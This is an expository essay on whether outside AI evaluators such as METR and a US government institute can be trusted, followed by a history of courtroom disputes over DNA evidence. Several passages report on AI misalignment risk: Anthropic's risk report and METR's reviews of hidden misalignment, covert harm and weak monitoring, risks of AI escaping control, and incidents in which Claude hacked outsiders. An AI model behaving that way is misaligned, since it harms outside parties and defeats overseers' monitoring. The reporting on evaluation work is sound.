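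Opposition to data centres is separate from concern about catastrophic AI risk. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49 percent of Americans opposed a new data centre in their area and 21 percent supported it. People may oppose one because of their electricity bills without having any view about AI escaping human control, and people who fear extinction may not mind having one nearby. Fear of losing work to AI is another separate concern, and a more partisan one. In the same survey, half of employed Democrats were worried about it, compared with 32 percent of employed Republicans.

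Politicians have not divided neatly by party either. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. But in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have discouraged states from regulating AI, and in September 2026 more than a dozen Republicans contradicted Trump about the danger of AI.

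Climate change was once in a similar position. In the late 1990s, Republicans and Democrats gave Gallup similar answers about whether global warming had already begun. About ten years later their answers were far apart, even though the evidence had become stronger. If AI risk were going the same way, a partisan gap might appear first among the people who follow the subject most closely. Pollsters could check whether the gap is wider among people who are well informed about AI than among those who know little about it.

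## Can an outside evaluator be trusted by both sides?

In the example of Nora and Sam, Sam ignored a report because he thought the evaluator was an alarmist. Supporters and opponents of AI regulation both tend to distrust real evaluators. A supporter may suspect that evaluators go easy on the companies that give them access, while an opponent may suspect that they exaggerate dangers so that governments will impose rules. METR, the nonprofit whose staff helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, faced both accusations within a week in September 2026.

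### What makes an evaluator independent

An evaluator's independence depends mostly on who pays it, who chooses its questions, how much access it gets, who decides what to publish, and where its staff come from. No kind of evaluator does well on all of these.

| Evaluator | Who pays | Who chooses the questions | Access | Who decides what to publish | Where staff come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
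| A company's own team | The company | The company | The fullest | The company | Employees, who often own shares |
| A nonprofit, such as METR | Donors, though companies give free use of their models | The evaluator and the company, by negotiation | Whatever the company grants | The evaluator, within limits the company sets | AI companies and safety groups |
| A commercial firm, such as Accenture or Booz Allen | The client | Mostly the client | Whatever the contract allows | Usually the client | Consulting, security and technology firms |
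| A government institute | Taxpayers | Officials | Voluntary in the United States | Officials | The civil service, universities and AI companies |

METR takes no payment from AI companies. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR asked donors for about $5 million for each of its main areas of work in 2026. But it does accept free use of the companies' models, which would otherwise be a large expense.

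An evaluator's right to publish matters even if the company never changes a word of its reviews. Suppose an evaluator writes ten accurate reviews, four of them harsh, and the company blocks two of the harsh ones. Readers would see eight reviews, of which 25 percent were harsh instead of 40 percent.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, has written a standard for independence called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found large gaps in it. The standard includes a question about whether evaluators work for the company while they are evaluating it, but not about whether they have just left or are about to join. The journal PNAS, by comparison, expects authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months. One METR evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing the company. METR disclosed this,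 but could still correctly answer "No" to the standard's question about employment.

Commercial evaluators can have ties to a competitor of the company they assess. In November OpenAI chose Goodfire, an interpretability company, as one of its assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose any stake that Anthropic still held, but would not rule out the arrangement because of it. An investor that competes with the assessed company might gain from a harsh report, so the worry would be that the evaluator is too harsh, rather than too lenient as is usually feared.

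Evaluators with better access are often less independent. People inside a company know its systems best and depend on it most, while someone testing the public version of a model can speak freely but may miss what matters. Anthropic tried to get around this in October by giving a METR team access much like that of its own employees. It explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, so it would let outsiders see the information and report their conclusions. It wanted evaluators who were experts, held no shares in the company and did not depend on it. But Anthropic chose the evaluators and could end the arrangement.

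### The attacks on METR

Amodei had promised this access in his September essay, where he named METR as a possible evaluator and compared the arrangement to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Attacks on METR grew sharply soon afterwards. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics objected to METR's links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into preventing an AI catastrophe. They also objected to its links with the companies. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and an Anthropic employee had just moved to METR.

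METR replied that it takes no funding from the leading AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. The second point answers the charge that an investigator's husband was on the board of the organisation under investigation. It does not establish whether he and OpenAI were already discussing the position during the investigation. A stricter disclosure rule would have covered such discussions.

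The most detailed criticism came from Gyges, who wants companies to face more oversight. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers its title question with a flat no. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR's staff also know that Anthropic can send them away, which a bank can't do to its regulator.

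Gyges's argument about money is weaker. Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and that programme gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits that this is a guess. The free use of models is an established fact and a more direct form of dependence.

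On 21 September an American campaign group, Foundation for Freedom Online, attacked METR from the other direction. Its article *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) likens AI safety researchers to the people who worked against online disinformation, whom the group regards as censors, and calls them "a partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts". The article is right that Anthropic named METR as an evaluator and that some investors in AI companies fund safety work. But its first example of someone who moved from policing speech to shaping AI is an adviser to an OpenAI grant programme, not a member of METR. Its description of companies commissioning evaluations could also leave readers thinking that companies pay METR. It then discusses the political opinions of METR's chief executive, but even if it described them correctly, they wouldn't make METR's measurements wrong.

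Critics of METR have interests too. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 Twitter posts and traced much of the campaign against AI safety groups to accounts linked to the White House, the AI industry and political groups the industry funds. Some of the busiest critics had no known links to the industry, though, and a few were on the left. Johnston searched for particular arguments and then studied the accounts promoting them, so his figures don't measure how common such criticism was among the public. An industry motive doesn't make a criticism false, any more than METR's friendships make its findings false.

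AI companies and safety officials defend the ties by pointing out that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at a leading company are well placed to test its models. This explains why the ties exist, but not why people with ties should make the final judgement. Medicine has the same difficulty. Bak-Coleman writes that when American heart specialists draw up treatment guidelines, an expert with a tie to a company that makes a competing drug may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

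METR could cut its ties to AI companies and still not satisfy people who think it exaggerates danger, and hiring conservatives would not satisfy Gyges. Some politicians on both sides were willing to listen to METR anyway. On 30 September its president, Chris Painter, testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley, with Andy Kim as the senior Democrat. Painter said that policymakers needed reliable information about what people had observed AI systems doing (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

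### A review that either side could quote

In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page report on the risks from its models. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment here means that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic supports the rating with eight claims, including that the models probably can't do much harm covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely given how the company trains and tests its models, and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the cases it considered.

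On 20 October, METR published its assessment of this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave much less weight to the safeguards and the training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the report's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

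Each side could accurately cite the independent evaluators. An opponent of regulation could write that they agree the risk from Anthropic's models is low, and a supporter could write that they found the company's safety case far from adequate. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports both findings in one heading, "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low", but most campaigners would have little reason to do so.

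Both short versions leave out the most useful finding. If the risk was low because the models weren't capable enough to do serious damage, there is less reason for reassurance with each more capable model, and Anthropic's methods may not detect when the risk is no longer low. A legislator who opposes new rules today could accept this and still want to know what would happen a year later.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it. They stated that Anthropic made no cuts and that they had not changed their conclusions. Their criticism is fairly easy to believe, since Anthropic would have preferred that it not be published. Their agreement that the risk was low is weaker evidence, because they depended on Anthropic's own account of the facts.

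Two weeks later METR published the first results of its closer access, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), about the danger that AI might speed up AI research too fast for anyone to control. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

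This time the evaluators saw far more, but readers saw little of the evidence that had persuaded them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say how far they depended on the missing material. METR also wrote that much of that material had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgement, which its critics refuse to do.

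Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the July attack, had already argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An accountant can check a company's books in private because accountants agree on what correct books look like. There is no such agreement about AI, so Cotra thought experts needed to see the evidence and argue over it before anyone could develop a standard to audit against.

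### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also rely on employees who will talk to them, because documents are rarely clear without explanation. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said that an investigation had found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

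The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the three wrote that he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. They feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals would discourage other staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

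Both accounts could be partly true. A company that welcomes an evaluator can still have good reason to punish an employee who breaks a rule by giving away secrets, even if the employee was trying to help the evaluator do honest work. Outsiders can't judge the two accounts without knowing what the three shared and what the rules allowed. But whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may have affected evaluations. An engineer who wonders whether he could lose his job for answering METR's question may give a shorter answer, and METR couldn't know what he left out.

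### A government evaluator and the White House

A government institute needs neither donors nor fees, and people on both sides might accept it more readily than a nonprofit with ties to the industry. The American institute, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Commerce Department. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.) By November its position looked weak. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The government had hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months.

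Two former officials, speaking anonymously, also said that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials there, under the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. The commerce secretary had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre six months earlier, well before the July attack. The plan therefore can't have been purely a reaction to the September dispute, although the dispute made it more controversial.

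Critics fear that the White House will alter or suppress CAISSI's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that working closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, since it has little of either. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre.

Nobody has shown that politics changed any of CAISSI's results. But people who worry about AI would not be much reassured if an agency that answers to Trump's aides declared a model safe. Trump's supporters, however, would find a warning from it much harder to dismiss than one from METR. CAISSI could therefore be unusually able to persuade sceptics, but only if it published its findings, and in August members of Congress were already asking why it had stopped publishing them.

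### Companies that warn about their own products

AI companies know more about their models than any evaluator does, and have more at stake in what people believe about those models. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) examined what the two companies might gain from their September warnings. Both were expected to sell shares to the public, and a reputation for caution could help them raise money. The warnings could also help them shape the rules they would have to follow. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, thought the companies were more comfortable with talk of extinction than with questions about present harms, such as the military use of AI. Anthropic answered that it had called for regulation for years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

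Sacks had already linked the warnings to competition from open-source models. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) made a similar point about cheaper Chinese models, which were reducing the American companies' commercial lead.

In a public reply to Nathan Calvin of Encode, which Mowshowitz reproduced, Amodei argued that Anthropic had made sacrifices for its principles. His examples included supporting California's SB 53 when regulation was unpopular and putting strict biological safeguards on its models. Such sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than essays, but Amodei acknowledged that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each one.

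One of Calvin's complaints suggests that an AI company can benefit both from warning that AI in general is dangerous and from the belief that its own product's failures come merely from wrong settings. Anthropic wrote a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders, and blamed a "misconfiguration" rather than misaligned goals. It later backed away from the letter, and Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled this better. A company's most believable statements are therefore specific admissions about its own models, which serve neither interest.

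The White House is partly responsible for the companies' influence over the rules. One of its officials told Curi that the leading companies "need to come to a consensus on what they want", and the administration's framework is voluntary. OpenAI proposed a voluntary public system for reporting incidents, with outside auditors for the more complex cases. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies review one another's models. A competitor would have the expertise and no wish to protect the company under review, but it would have a strong incentive to exaggerate any fault it found.

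### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

Even a trusted evaluator achieves little if companies ignore the results. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for company responses to 449 outside evaluation reports that governments, universities and evaluation groups had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings, of which 179 met the researchers' criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of those (86 percent), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had made public and linked to the finding.

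Companies may have acted on some of the 86 percent of serious findings counted as having no response, because a company that quietly fixed a problem, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. A company can also respond by rewriting its argument, though this doesn't make a model any safer. METR (2026) first found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, then published an updated review that took account of the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

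Governments did little more than the companies. The researchers looked for policy effects from a slightly larger set of 211 adverse findings and found them for 40. Only one of those 40 involved binding action. They compared this with food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, where oversight bodies have formal powers, and recommended similar arrangements for AI, including formal ways to get a response from the company and check that it has fixed the problem. Under such a system, a company could still call its evaluator biased, but it would also have to respond to the finding.

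## How did the courtroom dispute over DNA evidence end?

In the late 1980s, American courts began to judge DNA evidence, which was powerful, new and supplied mostly by interested parties. Eminent scientists contradicted each other under oath, and the dispute became known as the "DNA wars". It had mostly ended within about ten years. Better evidence helped to end it, but so did new rules for laboratories, a change of technology and an article in which two former opponents announced that it was over.

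### A test that judges liked

The British geneticist Alec Jeffreys developed DNA profiling in the mid-1980s, and police in England first used it in a double murder case. It relies on places in human DNA where a short sequence repeats, because the number of repeats varies widely between people. In the original method, a laboratory cut the DNA with an enzyme, sorted the pieces by length in a slab of gel, and attached a radioactive probe to the pieces from one site. The probe left dark bands on X-ray film, usually two for each person, because everyone inherits one copy of the site from each parent. If the bands from a bloodstain lined up with a suspect's, the laboratory declared a match.

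American judges accepted DNA evidence quickly. Kaye (2025), in *Reference Guide on Human DNA Identification Evidence*, quotes a judge who in 1988 thought it the greatest advance in the search for truth since cross-examination. Defence lawyers rarely brought their own experts, and many could not have afforded them. According to Dougherty (1991), in *Beyond People v. Castro*, prosecutors had used DNA evidence in at least 185 cases by January 1990. Private companies did much of the testing. One of them, Lifecodes, counted 95 criminal cases in which courts had admitted its results, and the prosecution had called the company in all but two.

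### The blood on Joseph Castro's watch

On 5 February 1987, somebody stabbed Vilma Ponce and her two-year-old daughter to death in the Bronx. Police arrested Joseph Castro, who had a small bloodstain on his watch and said the blood was his own. Lifecodes, a DNA testing company, matched DNA from the blood to Ponce. King reports in *DNA Forensic Testing Industry Faces Challenge to Credibility* that the company's scientists put the odds against a coincidence at 100 million to one.

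Castro's lawyers, Peter Neufeld and Barry Scheck, took the X-ray films to a scientific meeting at Cold Spring Harbor in late 1988 and showed them to Eric Lander, a mathematician turned geneticist. Scheck later told the Academy of Achievement that Lander, like his colleagues, had assumed that such a robust technique was bound to work in a crime laboratory. Lander changed his mind after seeing the films and testified for the defence at a twelve-week hearing.

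The hearing exposed several faults:

- At one site, the watch sample showed two extra bands. Lifecodes put them down to contamination but had not run the experiments that could have confirmed it.
- In a test of whether the blood was male or female, it had not run both a male and a female sample for comparison.
- It used one rule to declare a match and a different one to work out how common the pattern was. A laboratory that accepts loose matches has to count everyone who would match loosely, or the pattern will look rarer than it is.

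In an unusual step, experts from both sides met outside the courtroom and wrote a joint statement that the analysis had serious flaws, according to the Banbury Center's *DNA Technology and Forensic Science* (2017). Two scientists who had testified for the prosecution then testified again, this time for the defence, that the result at the disputed site was inconclusive.

The judge ruled in 1989 that DNA profiling in general passed the *Frye* test, because scientists accepted both the theory and the techniques. But Lifecodes had not carried out the techniques properly, so a jury could not hear that the blood matched Ponce's. It could hear that the blood was not Castro's, because nobody disputed that. Castro pleaded guilty before trial, so Lifecodes was probably right about whose blood it was, even though its work was not good enough to show it.

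By the time of the 1993 appeal in *People v. Golub*, Lifecodes had changed its methods. It was confirming matches by computer measurement and using the same rule for both steps. Even the defendant's expert conceded that the company had "cleaned up" its act.

### How rare is a match?

A second objection concerned the enormous odds that experts quoted to juries, and better laboratory work could not resolve it. The odds came from the random-match probability, which is the chance that an unrelated person picked at random would have the same DNA profile.

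Suppose a bloodstain shows two different variants at one site, and each makes up 5 percent of all the variants at that site in the population. The chance of inheriting the first from one's mother and the second from one's father is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. The reverse is equally likely, so about 0.5 percent of people, or 1 in 200, have this pair. If the stain has equally rare pairs at four sites, and the sites are independent, the probability is

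*(2 × 0.05 × 0.05)⁴ = 1 in 1.6 billion*

In December 1991 the geneticists Richard Lewontin and Daniel Hartl attacked the assumption of independence in the journal Science. People tend to marry within religious, national and other groups, and a variant that is rare in the whole population may be common in one of those groups. Someone with one of the group's typical variants is more likely to have the others, so multiplying the variants' frequencies makes the profile seem rarer than it is. Ranajit Chakraborty and Kenneth Kidd replied in the same issue that the differences between groups were too small to matter much in practice. At the time, nobody had enough data on small groups to be sure.

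This exchange mattered in court because, under *Frye*, scientists must generally accept a method before it can be used as evidence. A fierce argument in a leading journal was evidence that they did not, and it helped persuade the supreme courts of several states to keep the odds from juries. Lempert (1997), in *After the DNA Wars*, suggests that using the argument in court made it worse, since anything a scientist published might be cited in the next trial. The two sides were partly arguing about whether a scientific dispute existed.

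A committee of the National Research Council offered a compromise in 1992, called the ceiling principle. For each variant, laboratories would use the highest frequency found in any of several population groups, and never less than 10 percent for the time being. In the example above, the chance of a match at one site would rise from 1 in 200 to 1 in 50, and at all four sites to

*(2 × 0.10 × 0.10)⁴ = 1 in 6.25 million*

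The committee expected both sides to accept a figure that gave the defendant the benefit of the doubt. Lempert, a committee member, explains that the plan partly backfired because the report made it look as if scientists no longer accepted ordinary multiplication, even though nearly everyone agreed that the true probability was no higher than the cautious figure. The new method also gave lawyers something else to argue about. In *People v. Venegas*, the California Supreme Court overturned a rape conviction with a 65-year sentence because the FBI had applied the committee's method incorrectly.

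### The error that multiplication leaves out

Lewontin and Hartl had another complaint, which received less attention. One laboratory had reported odds of 1 in 738 trillion, and they called figures like that "terribly misleading" because the calculations left out the chance of a laboratory mistake, such as swapping two labels or contaminating one sample with another.

Suppose a laboratory wrongly reports a match once in every 1,000 comparisons between samples from different people. If it compared the bloodstain with 10 million people who had nothing to do with the crime, it could expect these results:

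| Assumed frequency of each variant | Random-match probability | True coincidences | Mistaken reports of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 1.6 billion | 0.006 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 6.25 million | 1.6 | 10,000 |

The population geneticists were arguing over a 256-fold difference that would hardly change the chance of an innocent person appearing to match, which is about 1 in 1,000.

Nobody knew the real error rate, and measuring a low one takes many tests. A laboratory that makes no errors in 100 tests with known answers could still have an error rate of almost 3 percent. Even after 1,000 tests without an error, the rate could be as high as 0.3 percent, which is far more than 1 in 6.25 million.

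Lawyers and judges have often mistaken these figures for the probability that a defendant is innocent. Lempert gives the example of a man who was in jail when a rape took place. Even if his DNA matches and only one person in a million has that profile, somebody else committed the crime.

### Peace is declared

On 27 October 1994, *Nature* published an article by Lander and Bruce Budowle, who had helped design the FBI's DNA programme. Five years earlier, Lander had complained that laboratories had to meet higher standards to diagnose a sore throat than to help put someone on death row. According to BioWorld (1994), the two men now wrote that "the DNA fingerprinting wars are over". They counted more than 400 scientific papers, 100 conferences and 150 court decisions, and offered their past opposition to each other as a reason to trust them.

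The two opponents could accept each other's figures because they had decided that the difference didn't matter. They wrote that a jury needs to know only that a profile is very rare. When police have found a suspect by other means, it makes no difference whether the probability is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100 million.

O. J. Simpson was about to stand trial for murder, and news magazines were calling DNA evidence controversial. Lander and Budowle said they also wanted to correct that impression among the public.

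Not everyone agreed that the dispute was over. Lempert called the article a "private truce" that suggested everyone else was included. Hartl responded in Nature within weeks, in *Forensic DNA Typing Dispute* (1994). Hartl was also among the critics who complained, in *DNA Fingerprinting Loci Do Show Population Differences* (Sawyer, Podelski and colleagues), that Budowle had dismissed evidence of differences between groups without a proper statistical test. But even the critics were now disputing less. The Harvard Crimson's *Fingering Statistics on OJ's DNA* (1994) noted that Lewontin and Hartl objected to the statistics and not to the laboratory technique.

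A second National Research Council committee dropped the ceiling principle in 1996. It found ordinary multiplication generally sound for broad population groups and recommended a correction for cases involving smaller ones. For a person with two different variants, whose frequencies are *p* and *q*, the corrected probability at one site is

*2 × [θ + (1 − θ)p] × [θ + (1 − θ)q] ÷ [(1 + θ)(1 + 2θ)]*

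Here θ (theta) measures how much more alike members of a group are than people in the wider population. If θ is zero, the formula reduces to 2*pq*, the ordinary calculation. British guidance uses 0.03 and describes that value as cautious enough for almost any case. With that value, the four-site example comes to about 1 in 62 million, between the two earlier figures.

The 1996 report did not set off a comparable fight, and courts went back to admitting the odds. In *People v. Soto* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that population geneticists generally accepted multiplication even without a correction.

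The committee did not resolve the objection about laboratory error. It argued that a laboratory's past record does not give the chance of a mistake in a particular case, and that a worried defendant could have the sample retested. Lempert thought this avoided the basic issue. Some experts still want juries to hear an error rate alongside the odds, but Kaye reports that courts have been unreceptive, so this part of the dispute ended procedurally.

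### Did the critics get an answer?

The simplest account is that the dispute ended because the science improved enough to answer the critics' objections. Harry Edwards, a federal judge who helped lead a major review of forensic science, took roughly this view in PBS's *Judge Harry T. Edwards*. He described DNA as "real science at work" and doubted that anyone would find scientific truth in an adversarial process. Roeder (1994) supports him on the statistics, arguing in her review *DNA Fingerprinting* that people's DNA varies so much that small errors in the population model make little difference in most cases.

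In *Truth Machine*, Lynch, Cole and colleagues (2008) study the dispute in Britain and the United States and conclude that it ended through laboratory standards, record-keeping, new technique and public declarations as well as argument. They call one chapter "Fixing Controversy, Performing Closure". On this view, the article in Nature helped to end the dispute as well as reporting that it was over, because a judge who had to decide whether scientists agreed could now point to two famous opponents who said they did.

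Record-keeping matters in Lynch and colleagues' account because jurors can't check the chemistry. They have to trust that the tube on the laboratory bench holds the blood from the watch, and their main reason for trusting it is a trail of labels, signatures and written procedures. Lynch and colleagues point out that DNA evidence is as open to clerical mistakes as any other evidence. Simpson's lawyers, who included Scheck and Neufeld, concentrated on how the police had collected and handled the blood, and the jury acquitted him.

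Standards did become stricter. A technical working group had issued three sets of guidelines by 1994, and a federal law that year required regular proficiency tests for the FBI and for laboratories that used the national DNA database or received federal money. Analysts usually know when they are taking these known-answer tests and may be more careful than usual, which is a human version of evaluation awareness. Kaye notes that disguised tests would better indicate the quality of everyday work. Few laboratories have to take them, because police and prosecutors would need to invent a realistic case each time.

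The change of technique may have mattered most. Laboratories switched to a method that copies a tiny amount of DNA many times and examines much shorter repeats. A machine reports the number of repeats as a whole number, so analysts no longer had to judge whether two smudged bands were in the same place. Testing more sites also became practical. The American database started with 13 and now uses 20. At 13 sites, even the cautious assumption of 10 percent gives odds of about 1 in 12 billion trillion. No plausible difference between population groups would make such a match look like a coincidence, so Lewontin and Hartl's objection no longer mattered, even though it was as correct as before.

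Each account fits a different part of the dispute. The argument over population groups ended much as Edwards would expect, because researchers could answer the critics' question by collecting data. Castro's case fits his view less well. Scientists had assumed that the method was working until two defence lawyers showed them the films, so the problem came to light through the adversarial process, but the scientists then had to meet outside the courtroom to agree on what was wrong. The objection about laboratory error fits *Truth Machine* best, because it faded from the courts without anyone answering it.

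Both sides also had a use for DNA evidence. Neufeld and Scheck went on to found the Innocence Project, which by 2017 had helped to clear 350 people, 20 of whom had spent time on death row. Because DNA tests could help free clients as well as convict them, defence lawyers had good reason to want the tests done properly rather than discredited. That probably helped to prevent a permanent split between the two sides.

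### Mixtures

Lander and Budowle wrote about fairly large samples from one person. As the tests became more sensitive, police began to send laboratories smaller traces, such as the cells several people had left on a gun by touching it.

A mixture of DNA from more than one person is much harder to interpret. Each person has at most two variants at a site, so a sample with four variants (A, B, C and D) comes from at least two people. If there were exactly two, one might have A and B and the other C and D, but the pairs could also be A and C with B and D, or A and D with B and C. With more people, there are more possible combinations. In a very small sample, some variants may not show up, and stray signals can look like real variants.

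For years, analysts interpreted DNA mixtures largely by judgement. Kaye describes a small study in which 17 analysts examined a mixture from a real gang-rape case without knowing the background, and reached different conclusions from the two who had worked on the case. A statewide review in Texas of how laboratories interpreted mixtures led the Texas Forensic Science Commission (2016) to audit the Austin police laboratory.

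In September 2016, President Barack Obama's science advisers accepted DNA analysis of samples from one person and of simple mixtures from two, but thought that methods for more complex mixtures needed more supporting evidence. The Justice Department indicated that it would ignore their recommendations, according to The Intercept's *FBI and DOJ Vow to Continue Using Junk Science Rejected by White House Report* (2016). Some forensic scientists also objected, and the science advisory board of the DC Department of Forensic Sciences cited reviews that accused the advisers of misusing statistics and ignoring existing data.

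### Software that few outsiders can read

Most laboratories now use software to interpret complex mixtures. The two best-known programs are STRmix, from New Zealand, and TrueAllele, from the American company Cybergenetics. They consider many combinations of profiles that could have produced the sample and calculate how well each one fits. The result is a likelihood ratio:

*probability of the data if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the data if an unknown person did instead*

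A likelihood ratio of 1,000 means that the DNA data are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed to the sample than if they didn't. It doesn't mean that the suspect is 1,000 times more likely to be guilty than innocent.

The software can find strong evidence where people find little. Cybergenetics (2023) describes a Pennsylvania rape case in which the county laboratory's statistic was in the hundreds of thousands and TrueAllele's was in the quadrillions. An appeals court called the second figure "evidence of a completely different magnitude". The larger number isn't necessarily wrong, because the older method ignored much of the information in the sample. Two programs can also disagree. *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* examines a federal case in which both programs' results supported the view that the suspect had not contributed to the sample, but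 STRmix gave a ratio of 24 and TrueAllele gave at least 1.2 million. The difference came from choices about how to model the data.

Defence lawyers have asked to see the programs' source code, and companies have replied that it is a trade secret. In 2016 a federal judge ordered New York City to let a defence expert examine the city's own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool. The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) reports that the expert found a flaw that tended to overestimate the likelihood of guilt. The city switched to STRmix, whose makers had acknowledged errors that affected 60 cases in Australia.

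In New Jersey, prosecutors wanted a court to find TrueAllele reliable without letting an expert for the defendant, Corey Pickett, examine its code. Pickett's lawyers offered to have the expert sworn to secrecy (Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic, 2021). The trial judge denied access to the code, but an appeals court granted it in 2021.

Companies now offer some access on their own terms. Cybergenetics says it lets legal teams run TrueAllele and read the code in confidence. A licence from STRmix (2024) lets the defence use the program for 60 days, for one case only, and forbids reverse-engineering the code.

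Reading the code may not be the best check. Researchers can learn how often a program is wrong by testing it on DNA mixtures they prepared themselves, whereas someone could read thousands of lines of code without finding that out. But a test can miss an error that arises only in unusual samples, and reading the code may reveal it. Some defence lawyers argue that neither check is enough and that independent engineers should verify the software, as they would in other safety-critical fields.

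Most judges have sided with the companies. Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele, reports in *Appellate Decisions* (2026) that by March 2026 courts had admitted the software's results more than fifty times after a challenge, and that all nine appeals over its reliability had failed.

The latest of those appeals came from Hunter Anderson, whom federal prosecutors in Pennsylvania had charged with illegally possessing a gun. The state laboratory had found the DNA on the gun too complex to interpret. TrueAllele treated the DNA as a mixture from four people and produced a ratio of more than a trillion linking Anderson to the gun, according to Cybergenetics' *US v. Anderson* (2024).

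On 26 March 2026, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware upheld the use of DNA evidence from the program TrueAllele under *Daubert* in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (Bove, 2026). According to FindLaw, the judges relied on dozens of validation studies, the program's very low rate of false positives and its wide use in crime laboratories. The National Law Review reports that they also rejected Anderson's demand for the source code because they considered the existing independent tests sufficient. A defendant in New Jersey may therefore get access to TrueAllele's code in a state court but be refused it in a federal court in the same city.

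## Why did fingerprint evidence survive scientific criticism?

DNA analysts had to defend their statistics and laboratory work within a few years of first testifying in court. Fingerprint examiners had testified in American courts since 1911, often claiming to be certain, but for nearly a century nobody ran a large study of how often they were wrong. When scientists criticized this lack of testing, most judges kept admitting fingerprint evidence.

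### How an examiner compares two prints

A print from a crime scene, called a latent print, is often small, smudged or distorted. The examiner compares it with a clearer print from a known person. Both show a pattern of ridges, and much of the work concerns the places where a ridge ends or splits in two, which examiners call points. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Analysis: the examiner studies the latent print and decides whether it is clear enough to use.
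2. Comparison: the examiner puts the prints side by side and looks for points that agree in position, direction and the number of ridges between them.
3. Evaluation: the examiner decides that the prints came from the same finger, that they came from different fingers, or that the result is inconclusive.
4. Verification: a second examiner repeats the work, often knowing what the first one concluded.

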